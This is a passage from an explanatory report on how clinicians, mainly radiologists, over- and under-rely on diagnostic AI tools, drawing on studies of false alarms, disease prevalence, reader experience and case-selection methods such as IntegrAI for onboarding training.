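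A course that only told radiologists to trust the AI more would help the second patient but harm the first, whose estimate would rise to 63% if they gave the AI full weight. Radiologists would need to learn when the AI is likely to have detected something they haven't.

The finding that uncertain predictions do harm comes directly from the experiment, but the explanation depends on a statistical model. Agarwal and colleagues chose this model from three candidates and had not registered the modelling in advance. They also leave open whether radiologists combine evidence badly or reason correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Training could probably correct a mistaken idea more easily than a poor way of combining evidence.

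### False alarms and distrust

Radiologists who use AI every day can be much more dismissive than the weight of 0.26 suggests. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a national US network that reads scans remotely. All had access to a commercial program that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans. Of the 65, 33 agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their own interpretation. Only two, neither of them among the 23 neuroradiologists, agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

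False alarms were the main complaint. Only 12 of the 65 respondents considered them acceptably rare, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. In their comments, respondents blamed the false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts, such as those caused by a patient moving.

The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how many correct marks these radiologists dismissed. A radiologist who distrusts a conflicting result may still look at the scan again, which is usually the right response. Twenty respondents said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, so even an AI they distrusted could influence them.

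Some of the distrust is also justified, because an alarm is less likely to be right when a competent radiologist has just looked and found nothing. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports results for other bleed-detection programs on 3,902 examinations, 176 of which showed a bleed. At least one of the three programs marked 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and at most 209 examinations without a bleed set off an alarm. So when a program reported a bleed and the first radiologist had not, a bleed was present at least 10% of the time (24 of 233).

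A radiologist who dismissed every such alarm could be right nearly nine times out of ten and still miss 14% of all the bleeds. A single program would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer bleeds. In the study, a second radiologist found 16 of the 24, but many hospitals have only one radiologist read each scan. If nobody tells her about the bleeds she missed, she will conclude from experience that the alarms are nearly always wrong.

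*From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasons for distrust from interviews with 18 radiologists. They worked at two hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and all had used AI. Seventeen named accuracy and reliability as key to their trust, and all 18 said that speed and time savings affected whether they would use a tool. They were reluctant to use a program that slowed them down, for example by producing too many false alarms to check. Three would accept some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the AI caught things that people miss. The radiologists' reasons for trusting or using a tool in general may differ from their reasons for rejecting a particular finding.

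### Loss of trust without feedback

Clinicians can also lose trust in an AI without ever learning whether its answers were right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. After a first answer, they saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, then the AI's verdict with a percentage for its confidence. Each participant had three examinations. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. (Some participants dropped out before the final rating, which may have affected the averages.)

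The AI deserved little trust, because it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, although it had performed well on images from the collection used to develop it. Since 12 of the 21 examinations showed no abnormality, a program that labeled every X-ray normal would have scored the same. The researchers never told participants the correct answers, so participants could judge the AI only by whether the heat maps looked sensible and how often it agreed with them. Because their own first answers were right only about half the time, some participants must have rated the AI lower for disagreeing with them when it was right.

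Students said they had changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's verdicts, and radiographers after 19.3%. Switching more often gave the students no clear advantage. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups, 13 percentage points for students and 14.7 for radiographers, but when it was wrong, students' accuracy fell more. Even when the AI was right, only 62.6% of participants' final answers were correct, up from 49.2% of their first answers. This gain is approximate, because the study scored first answers for each image and final answers for each examination. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, so results might differ in a clinic with proper screens.

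### When rejecting the advice is reasonable

When a radiologist reads an image, nobody knows yet whether the AI is right, so she can have good reasons for a rejection that later counts as underreliance. She can also dismiss an alarm without looking at it and be right by luck. Judging her decision requires knowing what she could have known about the tool and the patient.

One good reason to reject a tool's advice is that the tool performs poorly on the type of patient being treated. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a program on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones fragile. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. When they rejected a fracture that the AI had reported, they were right 24 times out of 27. A majority of radiologists is more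 reliable than one radiologist, so this doesn't show that a radiologist working alone could safely ignore the tool. But a clinic introducing it for these children should not teach staff to defer to it.

Another reason is that the radiologist has information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area in the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is more likely, but an AI given only the X-ray can't take the cough into account. Eight of the radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed said an ideal AI would take a broader view of the patient.

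This reason is easy to overuse. The experts who set the reference standard had the history and CheXpert did not, yet its predictions matched theirs better than most of the radiologists' did. Having the history also made no measurable difference to how much the radiologists gained from the AI's predictions. Missing information justifies rejecting the AI's advice when that information would change the answer for that patient, as the cough might, but it doesn't justify discounting the AI in general.

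Whether to check a disputed alarm also depends on how long checking takes. Suppose one disputed alarm in ten is a real bleed and each takes a minute to check. The radiologist would spend ten minutes for each extra bleed she found, which is clearly worth it. If the tool marked harmless cysts instead, she might do more good by spending those ten minutes on other patients. Time is a weaker reason to skip checking when false alarms are obvious at a glance, as many were in the comparison of bleed-detection programs.

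### Dismissed findings in clinical practice

Several recent studies have counted how often clinicians rejected AI findings on real patients, but few can show how many of the rejected findings were correct. The largest, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It tracked 117,063 scans in a US hospital system before and after the system introduced a commercial AI. Once the AI was in use, it reported a clot in about 107 of every 1,000 scans, and radiologists rejected about 17 of those 107 reports (15.9%).

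The rejection rate was about 30% in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had become too deferential. The hospital system had no independent reference standard, and some of the rejections will have been correct. If a quarter of the rejections were mistakes (an invented figure), radiologists would have missed about four clots that the AI had found for every 1,000 scans. More than 30% of patients with untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment.

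A rejection doesn't always mean the radiologist considered the advice. The software recorded whether each radiologist moved the cursor over the image the AI had picked out. One group did so for only 8% of alerts and another for 45%, but both agreed with the AI 81% of the time when it reported a clot. The first group may have been ignoring the alerts and the second checking them closely, in which case they would need different training.

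*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examines a hospital where radiologists could choose whether to consult a fracture-detection AI. A radiologist who specialises in bones and joints set the reference standard. Over two weeks, radiologists missed 57 of 567 fractures in their reports, all of which the AI had detected. The AI missed 37 that the radiologists found. The reports also contained about 19 false alarms, compared with about 31 from the AI. In an earlier period without the AI, radiologists had missed 68 of 621 fractures, so optional access made little difference.

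The 57 fractures are an upper limit on the correct findings the radiologists rejected, since they may never have opened the AI's results for some of them. It is also a little suspicious that no fracture was missed by both the AI and the radiologists. A second specialist might have found some that they all missed.

In breast screening, panels of radiologists seem less likely to act on a warning when it comes from an AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists, and a panel then discussed the flagged women and decided which to call back for more tests. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panels called back 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those called back had cancer. They called back only 4.6% of women flagged by only the AI, but 22% of those called back had cancer. Per 1,000 women flagged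 in each group, the panels therefore found about five cancers after a single radiologist's flag and ten after the AI's, while calling back a third as many women in the AI group.

These figures don't prove that the panels dismissed cancers the AI had found, because the panels may have picked out the few convincing AI findings and correctly rejected the rest. The researchers planned to check for cancers that appeared later among the women not called back. In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy quotes the lead author, Karen Dembrower, and her colleagues as saying that the question is how people interpret and act on the AI's findings.

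*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides firmer evidence of dismissed cancers, though from an experiment that did not affect patients' care. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The published table combines AI and human first readings, so it is unclear what share of the AI's correct findings the second readers dismissed.

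Hospitals could collect better figures themselves. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a pilot project that would let radiologists record their rejections of AI findings in the hospital's image archive. The project was discussed at a European radiology congress in March, where Sergey Morozov, one of the session's leaders, stressed that someone would have to check the rejected findings. Otherwise, the hospital would know how often its radiologists disagreed with the AI but not how often they were wrong to do so.

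## How reliance differs between tasks and between clinicians

One onboarding course can't serve every clinician, but the evidence favours varying it by task first and by stage of training second. Among qualified radiologists, years of experience are little help in predicting who will benefit from AI advice, and a better guide is how well the radiologist and the AI each detect a particular abnormality. Clinicians do respond differently to the same tool, but most hospitals would struggle to tailor the course to each person because measuring one person's response takes more cases than they could ask anyone to read.

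### Traits that failed to predict who benefits

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues to compare 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Each radiologist's error was the gap between their probability estimate and the experts' average, so a radiologist who said 70% when the experts averaged 95% had an error of 25 points.

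Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The AI's effect ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase. Because small samples exaggerate differences between people, Yu and colleagues had already adjusted each radiologist's figure towards the group average, more strongly where the figure was less certain.

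The researchers then looked for traits that would predict who benefited. In a survey, 136 of the radiologists reported their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these traits reliably predicted who benefited, and a model that combined all three did no better. The half of the radiologists it predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09.

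A perfect predictor would have split the radiologists into a half that improved by 0.47 points and a half that got worse by 0.36. The model's estimates had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of experience, but not one large enough to use for assigning radiologists to separate courses.

In a study of another tool, Küper and colleagues also found no significant difference in improvement between early-career and established dermatologists. In routine use of the pulmonary embolism tool, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported while others rejected almost none, and that these differences had no clear link to experience. The differences persisted after five years. Some of the variation may be due to chance, because the 389 radiologists read an average of about 300 scans each, and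 the AI would have reported a clot in only about 32 of those.

### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

A careless analysis will nearly always confirm the natural expectation that the least accurate readers gain most from AI, even when the AI has no effect. Suppose many radiologists each have a true accuracy of 80%, with or without the AI, and each reads 30 cases alone. By luck, about one in eight will get 21 or fewer right, and about one in eight will get 27 or more right. When they read 30 cases with the AI, both groups will average 24, so the low scorers will appear to gain at least three cases and the high scorers to lose at least three.

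This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. It creates a false pattern whenever researchers use the same unaided readings to identify weak readers and to calculate their improvement. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analysed their data this way, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring an extra 0.36 points of benefit, a highly significant result.

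To fix this, they measured a radiologist's improvement on one patient but estimated her skill from her unaided readings of all her other patients. A slip on that patient could then no longer make her look both weaker and more improved. They also corrected for noise in the skill estimates, which hides part of any real relationship between skill and benefit. After both corrections, unaided error no longer significantly predicted benefit. It did predict error with AI, so the radiologists who were better unaided were usually still better when everyone had the tool.

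Skill may matter more in combination with self-knowledge. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists in the experiment and scored their answers as right or wrong. He also measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI when calibration was equal, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more when accuracy was equal.

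Both associations are small, 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference between radiologists. Neither was significant when Martin restricted the analysis to a list of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample. His result is some reason to show clinicians their own accuracy, but it doesn't establish that better self-knowledge would make them use AI better.

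### Studies in which experience did matter

Beginners and experts differed much more in a study of eye disease. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 33 ophthalmologists in China to diagnose 154 photographs of the retina covering 21 conditions. They answered alone, then saw the AI's five most likely diagnoses, its five most likely lesions and heat maps of the suspicious areas. When the AI's top diagnosis conflicted with their own, trainees changed their answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for experts, who had 11 to 25 years' experience.

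The trainees also improved more than the experts. Their accuracy rose 24 percentage points, from 51.5% to 75.5%. Guo and colleagues report a 14.1% improvement for the experts, which must be a relative increase to fit their overall results. That is about nine points, from roughly 64% to 73%. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers grouped participants by career stage, not test score. Seeing each photograph a second time could account for some of the improvement, since no participants looked again without the AI.

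Lung pathologists showed a similar difference. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), juniors gained 12.5 percentage points and seniors 4.4, though only eight pathologists took part. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, also describes larger gains among less experienced readers. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports that many of the experience groups in the studies it reviewed had only one reader.

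Experience can also protect clinicians from bad advice, as it partly did in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, but residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation were as accurate as before.

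### Changing one's mind and gaining from it

These results are compatible because, as in the 200-case example, a reader who changes more answers doesn't necessarily get more right. Her net gain is the number of wrong answers she corrects minus the number of right answers she spoils, and it depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree. Suppose a trainee and an expert each disagree with an AI on 100 cases, and in each case either the reader or the AI is right. The trainee changes 75% of her answers and the expert changes 43%, about the rates in the retinal study, whether or not the AI is right.

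| AI is right in | Trainee's net gain | Expert's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 disagreements | 45 cases | 26 cases |
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 0 | 0 |
| 30 of 100 disagreements | −30 cases | −17 cases |

The retinal study resembled the top row. Of the diagnoses that participants changed, 70.4% went from wrong to right, 6.3% went from right to wrong, and the rest were wrong both times. Experts could have gained more by changing their diagnoses more often. The chest X-ray experiment was closer to the middle row, since its helpful and harmful changes nearly cancelled out. Its participants were also all qualified radiologists, whereas the retinal trainees were graduate students with less than three years of clinical experience. Experience may matter a great deal early in a career and much less after that.

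Beginners can trust AI advice too little as well as too much. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed middle-ear infections with advice that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice, so warning them against overreliance would have addressed only one of these errors. The advice influenced the most and least experienced physicians equally overall, but the most experienced ones used it better.

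### The accuracy gap between reader and AI

For each task, a planner first needs to know how often the AI is right when it and the clinician disagree. If it is right nine times out of ten, a clinician who always follows it corrects nine wrong answers for each right one she changes to a wrong one, so following the AI by default works well. At five times out of ten, always following it gains nothing, and the clinician benefits only if she can tell the good advice from the bad. Training therefore needs to be most detailed for tasks where the clinician and the AI are about equally accurate.

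A single tool can help more with some tasks than with others. With the lung pathology AI, pathologists' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, from 77%, on tissue examined during surgery, but by only five points, from 90%, on distinguishing types of lung cancer. Yu and colleagues found that more accurate predictions generally helped more on the chest X-ray tasks, but helped less for pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). A course that gives one accuracy figure for the whole tool would hide these differences.

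Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions helped radiologists when they were uncertain and harmed their performance when they were confident. This suggests teaching clinicians to consult the AI mainly when they are in doubt. That rule would fail when they confidently overlook an abnormality, so they would also need to learn which abnormalities they tend to miss this way.

### How easily the reader can check the advice

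A radiologist can confirm a fracture that an AI tool has marked by finding the broken edge of the bone. Advice about a faint distortion in breast tissue is much harder to check, because even a careful second look may leave her unsure.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* offers some indirect evidence, because it breaks down changed assessments by the type of sign on the mammogram. Clear signs are presumably easier to check than subtle ones. With the study's two reading positions combined, readers changed their assessment from suspicious to healthy in 22% of examinations with architectural distortion or asymmetry, which are subtle signs, but in only 8% of those with calcifications, which stand out more.

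In the researchers' table, a larger share of changes were wrong for calcifications than for subtle signs, although they conclude that wrong changes were more common with subtle signs. Of the 80 changes on subtle signs, 66 were correct because the woman was healthy. Of the 17 on calcifications, only five were correct. The readers deferred to the AI more often on the subtle signs, which were hard to check, and they were usually right to do so. They seldom dismissed a calcification, but when they did, the woman usually had cancer.

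Training can use this distinction. Readers need the habit of checking the image before they accept or reject advice that they can verify by looking. For other advice, they have to rely on what they have learned about the tool's accuracy on that kind of image.

### How common the disease is

The same breast-screening study shows how much readers' behaviour depends on the proportion of patients with cancer. Three radiologists working in pairs read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They read the set without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program.

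| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions in routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had previously detected and detected 16 they had missed. The AI's threshold helps explain this apparent overreliance. An earlier study had set the threshold to match radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening. The unusual number of cancers had made the radiologists more suspicious, and the AI's advice drew them back towards that level of specificity.

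Whether this is good for patients depends on how common cancer is. The radiologists lost 23 cancers overall and avoided 71 false alarms, about three for each cancer lost. If the rates shifted by the same amounts in a population where 0.6% of women have cancer, they would avoid about 500 false alarms for each cancer lost. (This illustrates the trade-off. It isn't a forecast, since radiologists in routine screening already raise few false alarms.)

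The comparison with routine screening is imperfect because different radiologists made the original decisions, and they could see the patient's biopsy history and reported symptoms. The round with AI also always came second. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of prevalence more cleanly, without AI. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Readers missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily work, where cancer was rare, than in the later reading.

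As with the aneurysm program, a flag is also less likely to be correct where disease is rare. In this test, 95% of the examinations the AI flagged showed cancer, but only about 10% would in ordinary screening. A course needs many diseased cases to show clinicians the AI's mistakes, so it should also state the proportions found in practice. Otherwise clinicians will learn to trust flags far too much.

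When a disease is rare, doctors can also agree with an AI often without trusting it. Radiologists agreed with the pulmonary embolism AI on 97% of scans where it found no clot and 84% where it found one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this difference as greater readiness to accept negative results. But a radiologist who ignored the AI and reported clots in a random 10% of scans would still agree with 90% of its negative results.

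### Labels, locations and measurements

When an AI tool gives only a label such as "pneumonia", the reader has to work out what it might have detected, so training has to concentrate on when the label tends to be right. If the tool marks a location, she can inspect it, and training can teach her to recognise the harmless features that the tool often marks. Training should also teach her to search the unmarked areas, because experienced mammogram readers missed cancers there.

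Clinicians may not find locations much more useful than labels. The ophthalmologists in the retinal study rated the heat maps 4.14 out of 5 for usefulness and the suggested diagnoses 4.03. They saw all the outputs at once, so the study can't separate the effect of each one on their decisions.

Measurements can be wrong by different amounts, and whether an error matters depends on how close the measurement is to a threshold for action. Suppose a tool measures lung nodules one millimetre too large on average, and a hospital orders a follow-up scan for nodules of 6 mm or more. A 12 mm nodule would get the scan either way, but a 5.5 mm nodule would typically be measured as 6.5 mm and get a scan that the hospital's rule doesn't call for. Clinicians would need to know the usual size and direction of the error and when to measure again by hand. This advice is based on arithmetic, not on experiments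 on how clinicians rely on measurements.

### How many cases it takes to profile one reader

Because no trait predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI, Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to measure each radiologist's response to it on representative cases before deciding whether to provide it. These measurements would also make personalised training possible, but the number of cases needed is a serious obstacle.

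In Martin's analysis, improvement with AI had a standard deviation of 9.38 percentage points across patients. For a single radiologist who read 60 patients, that implies a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, much larger than the average benefit of 0.5 points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 340 patients, each read with and without AI, or 34 hours of work at three minutes a reading. Testing a radiologist with a tool that reports only one abnormality would probably take even more patients, because radiologists in this experiment judged 15 abnormalities per patient.

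Yu and colleagues' method of pulling uncertain results towards the average shows how much a short test can reveal about one radiologist. Suppose radiologists' true benefits from AI differ with a standard deviation of one point, and one radiologist's measured benefit on 60 patients is three points above average. The best estimate of her true benefit is only 1.2 points above average. With fewer patients, the estimate would be even closer to the average, so her personalised course should differ less from everyone else's.

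Measuring reliance directly is no easier. In the 200-case example, the reader's 65% rate of resisting wrong advice is based on only 20 disagreements, so its margin of error is about 21 points. Reducing that to ten points would take nearly 90 such disagreements, or about 870 ordinary cases. A hospital could select cases that the AI gets wrong, but seeing many errors in a test may make clinicians more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

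Twenty disagreements of each kind are still enough to identify extreme readers. The hypothetical reader who almost always followed the AI resisted wrong advice in 1 of 20 cases, while the one who seldom changed her mind resisted it in all 20. Similar readers would be very unlikely to differ this much by chance. A sensible compromise is a shared course for each task, with separate versions for trainees and specialists, and extra practice for anyone who accepts or rejects the AI's advice far too often during the course.

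### What training should stress

The table below applies to one kind of finding at a time. A "skilled" reader is about as accurate on that finding as a specialist, and a "strong" AI is at least as accurate as a specialist. Checking is "easy" if a brief look at the image is usually enough to tell whether the AI is right. A tool can be strong on average but weak on a particular group of cases, so the same radiologist may need different advice for different images. "Evidence" means that clinicians had the problem in a study, not that training has been proven to solve it.

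| Reader | AI | Checking | What training should stress | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | Strong | Easy | Take the AI's findings seriously, but learn which normal features it tends to mark | Evidence: with AI, residents found more aneurysms and accepted more false marks |
| Less skilled | Strong | Hard | Follow the advice by default, and ask a senior colleague about case groups where it often fails | Partly evidence: misleading risk estimates harmed early-stage residents. The default is inference |
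| Less skilled | Weak | Easy | Confirm every finding on the image before reporting it | Inference |
| Less skilled | Weak | Hard | Answer before seeing the advice, and take doubts to a colleague | Partly evidence: wrong verdicts harmed radiography students more than qualified staff. The remedy is inference |
| Skilled | Strong | Easy | Look again whenever the AI disagrees, and practise on correct findings that other specialists missed | Partly evidence: radiologists' reports omitted fractures that an available AI had detected, though some may not have opened its results |
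| Skilled | Strong | Hard | Learn where the AI detects more than specialists do, and avoid counting the same sign twice | Evidence: Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists used accurate predictions poorly |
| Skilled | Weak | Easy | Dismiss familiar false alarms quickly, but keep checking unfamiliar ones | Inference: specialists already resisted most false aneurysm marks |
| Skilled | Weak | Hard | Search the whole image before opening the AI's result, and never treat "no mark" as "no disease" | Evidence: experienced readers lost cancers that the AI had missed. The remedy is inference |

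## Finding the cases that training should cover

An AI that is as accurate as radiologists overall can still be much worse on certain images, and a course can teach those exceptions only if someone has found them. A hospital could ask experienced users where the tool goes wrong, or break down its accuracy by type of image. Researchers have also written programs that search past cases for groups where people would do better if they used the AI differently. They tested these programs mainly on road images, exam questions and simulated readers, so using them to train doctors is still a proposal.

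### The records a search needs

IntegrAI is the program with which Mozannar and colleagues produced the material for their 2023 onboarding experiments. It works from five records for each case:

- *The case itself*, which must not come from the AI's training data. An AI tends to do better on images it has already learned from, so including them would hide its weaknesses.
- *The reference standard* for that case.
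- *A reader's answer without the AI.*
- *The AI's answer.*
- *Whether an untrained reader followed the AI.* In the road-image study, participants had a "Use AI Answer" button, and the program recorded whether they pressed it.

Few hospitals have all five. If radiologists write their reports with the AI's result in view, the archive has no record of the answers they would have given without it. To get those answers, the hospital usually has to ask radiologists to reread old cases in a study.

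Mozannar and colleagues had the same problem on a task where readers cost little to recruit. Their online participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, and 25 of them supplied answers and a record of when they followed the AI for 400 images. The search used about 7,000 images, so a statistical model predicted what people would have answered for the rest and whether they would have followed the AI. The researchers adjusted the model so that its simulated people were right as often overall as the real ones, but this doesn't guarantee that they were right on the same kinds of image. A case group containing 1% of the images would have about 70, and only about four of those would have real answers.

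### Choosing examples to remember

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) proposed teaching people with a small set of carefully chosen examples. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people make hard decisions by recalling similar cases. A radiologist who remembers the AI wrongly reporting pneumonia on a portable bedside X-ray, for example, would be wary of its advice on similar X-rays. On an X-ray unlike any she remembered, she would fall back on her old habits.

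The 2021 program simulates such a reader. It tries each case in the data as a teaching example, with different thresholds for how similar a later case must be for the lesson to apply. It keeps the combination that removes the most errors from the simulated reader's answers, then repeats the search for the remaining errors until the set is full.

This is a greedy search, which takes the best next step and never reconsiders earlier ones. It can miss the best set of lessons, but the researchers proved that the set it finds reduces error by at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as much as the best set of the same size would. The proof assumes that each lesson is right for every case it covers and that the reader applies it to exactly those cases, which no real reader would do.

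The researchers also tested what happens when the program lacks information about the reader. In one simulation, readers answered questions more accurately than the AI but followed it too often. Without teaching, their accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below what they would have achieved by always choosing whichever of the two was more reliable on that type of question. After 30 examples, the gap was:

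| What the program knew about the readers | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Their accuracy and their habits | 6.4 points |
| Their accuracy only | 6.9 points |
| Their habits only | 13.5 points |

A hospital that can collect only one kind of record should probably ask radiologists for their unaided answers. Rough figures may be enough. In simulations, the program's estimates of how often readers erred on each type of question could be off by 25 percentage points without a noticeable loss. But the simulated readers learned the way the program expected, so real readers might require better data.

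With the 2021 method, people had to work out what the cases around each example had in common, and many drew the wrong lesson. IntegrAI gives them a written description of what those cases share.

### How IntegrAI finds a case group

IntegrAI first turns each case into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar vectors. For the road images, it used CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a sentence describing it similar vectors. IntegrAI also adds the AI's answer to each case's vector, so a group can depend on both the image and the answer, as in "portable X-rays that the AI calls pneumonia".

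A case group is everything within a certain distance of a central point. Case i belongs to the group if

‖w ∘ (vᵢ − c)‖ < γ

where vᵢ is the case's vector, c is the centre and γ is the radius. The weights w, one for each number in the vector, allow the group to be strict about some features and lenient about others. The program tries the rules "use the AI" and "ignore the AI" in turn, and for each one it adjusts the centre, radius and weights to make the gain as large as possible:

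G(N) = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, habitᵢ) − ℓ(yᵢ, ruleᵢ)], added up over every case i in group N

Here yᵢ is the reference standard, habitᵢ is the answer a reader gives with her present habits, and ruleᵢ is the answer she would give if she followed the rule. The loss ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The gain is therefore the number of errors readers now make in the group minus the number they would make if they followed the rule.

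Because the formula starts from clinicians' habits, it can give a very different list of cases from a search for the AI's errors. If radiologists already dismiss what the AI reports on portable X-rays, teaching them to do so gains nothing, however often the AI is wrong on those images.

To qualify, a group must have a large enough gain and be neither too small nor too large. The same choice, to use or to ignore the AI, must also be the better one in most of its cases. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues required each group to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, with the same choice being better in at least 80% of its cases. They set the minimum gain at 2, which by the formula means only two more right answers in a data set of thousands, so a hospital would want a much higher minimum.

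When a group qualifies, the program adds it to the list and searches again, this time calculating the gain for a reader who has already learned the groups on the list. If the first group is portable X-rays, a second group of intensive care patients would add very little, because nearly all of them have portable X-rays. When a case belongs to several groups whose rules conflict, the rule shared by the majority of those groups applies.

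### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 200 portable X-rays on which the AI is right 70% of the time and readers working alone are right 85% of the time. When readers have the AI, they follow it half the time, regardless of who is right. They get 155 images right, which is half of the AI's 140 correct answers plus half of their own 170. If they ignored the AI, they would get 170 right, so the rule "ignore the AI here" has a gain of 15 correct answers.

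Now add 200 X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, which hide part of the left lung. Here the AI is right 90% of the time and readers only 70%. With the same habits, they get 160 right, and always using the AI would give 180, a gain of 20. If the reader's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the cases divide as follows:

| | Portable X-rays | Enlarged hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 119 | 126 |
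| Reader right, AI wrong | 51 | 14 |
| Reader wrong, AI right | 21 | 54 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 6 |
| Right answers with present habits | 155 | 160 |
| Right answers if she ignores the AI | **170** | 140 |
| Right answers if she uses the AI | 140 | **180** |

Only the two middle kinds of case affect the gain. On the portable X-rays, readers who ignore the AI keep an average of 25.5 right answers they would otherwise have given up (half of 51) and miss an average of 10.5 corrections (half of 21), which again gives a net gain of 15.

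The result would be different for readers who can tell good advice from bad. Suppose they accept the right advice in 17 of the 21 cases where they need it and resist the wrong advice in 36 of the 51. They get 119 + 17 + 36 = 172 cases right, and telling them to ignore the AI would lower that by two. IntegrAI has no rule for such readers, because its only options are "use" and "ignore". Mozannar and colleagues left a third option, weighing the AI's advice together with one's own reading, for later work. That option is the closest to what radiologists normally try to do.

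### From a case group to a sentence

A radiologist can't use a centre and a radius, so IntegrAI has a language model describe each group in words. This requires a short caption for every case. The language model receives the captions of 15 random cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a sentence that should distinguish cases inside the group from those outside.

The program then looks for cases that the sentence fits badly. It places the sentence on the same map as the images and finds the case outside the group that is closest to the sentence and the case inside the group that is furthest from it. It adds the captions of both cases to the examples and prompts for a new sentence. It can repeat these steps as often as needed.

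In Mozannar and colleagues' illustration, the group is highways at night without cars. The first description mentions the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. The search for counterexamples then finds a city street full of cars at night. Two rounds later, the description includes "clear and uncongested highway".

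The counterexamples seem to help less in general than they did in this case. For each of 73 everyday objects, the researchers gave the program all the pictures containing that object and measured how close its description was in meaning to the object's name. The score was 65 out of 100 when the language model was given only cases from inside the group, 67 when it was also given cases from outside, and 68 after ten rounds of counterexamples. The standard error was about three points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

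The descriptions from the road study were often too vague to use. One of the ten groups was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which covers most of what a driver sees. The exam questions produced clearer groups, such as psychology and logical fallacies. For those questions, the program also had the name of each subject, which suggests that hospitals could easily get clearer groups by supplying similar information. Image files usually record the type of scanner, the view and whether the X-ray was portable, and radiologists already have names for groups based on these facts.

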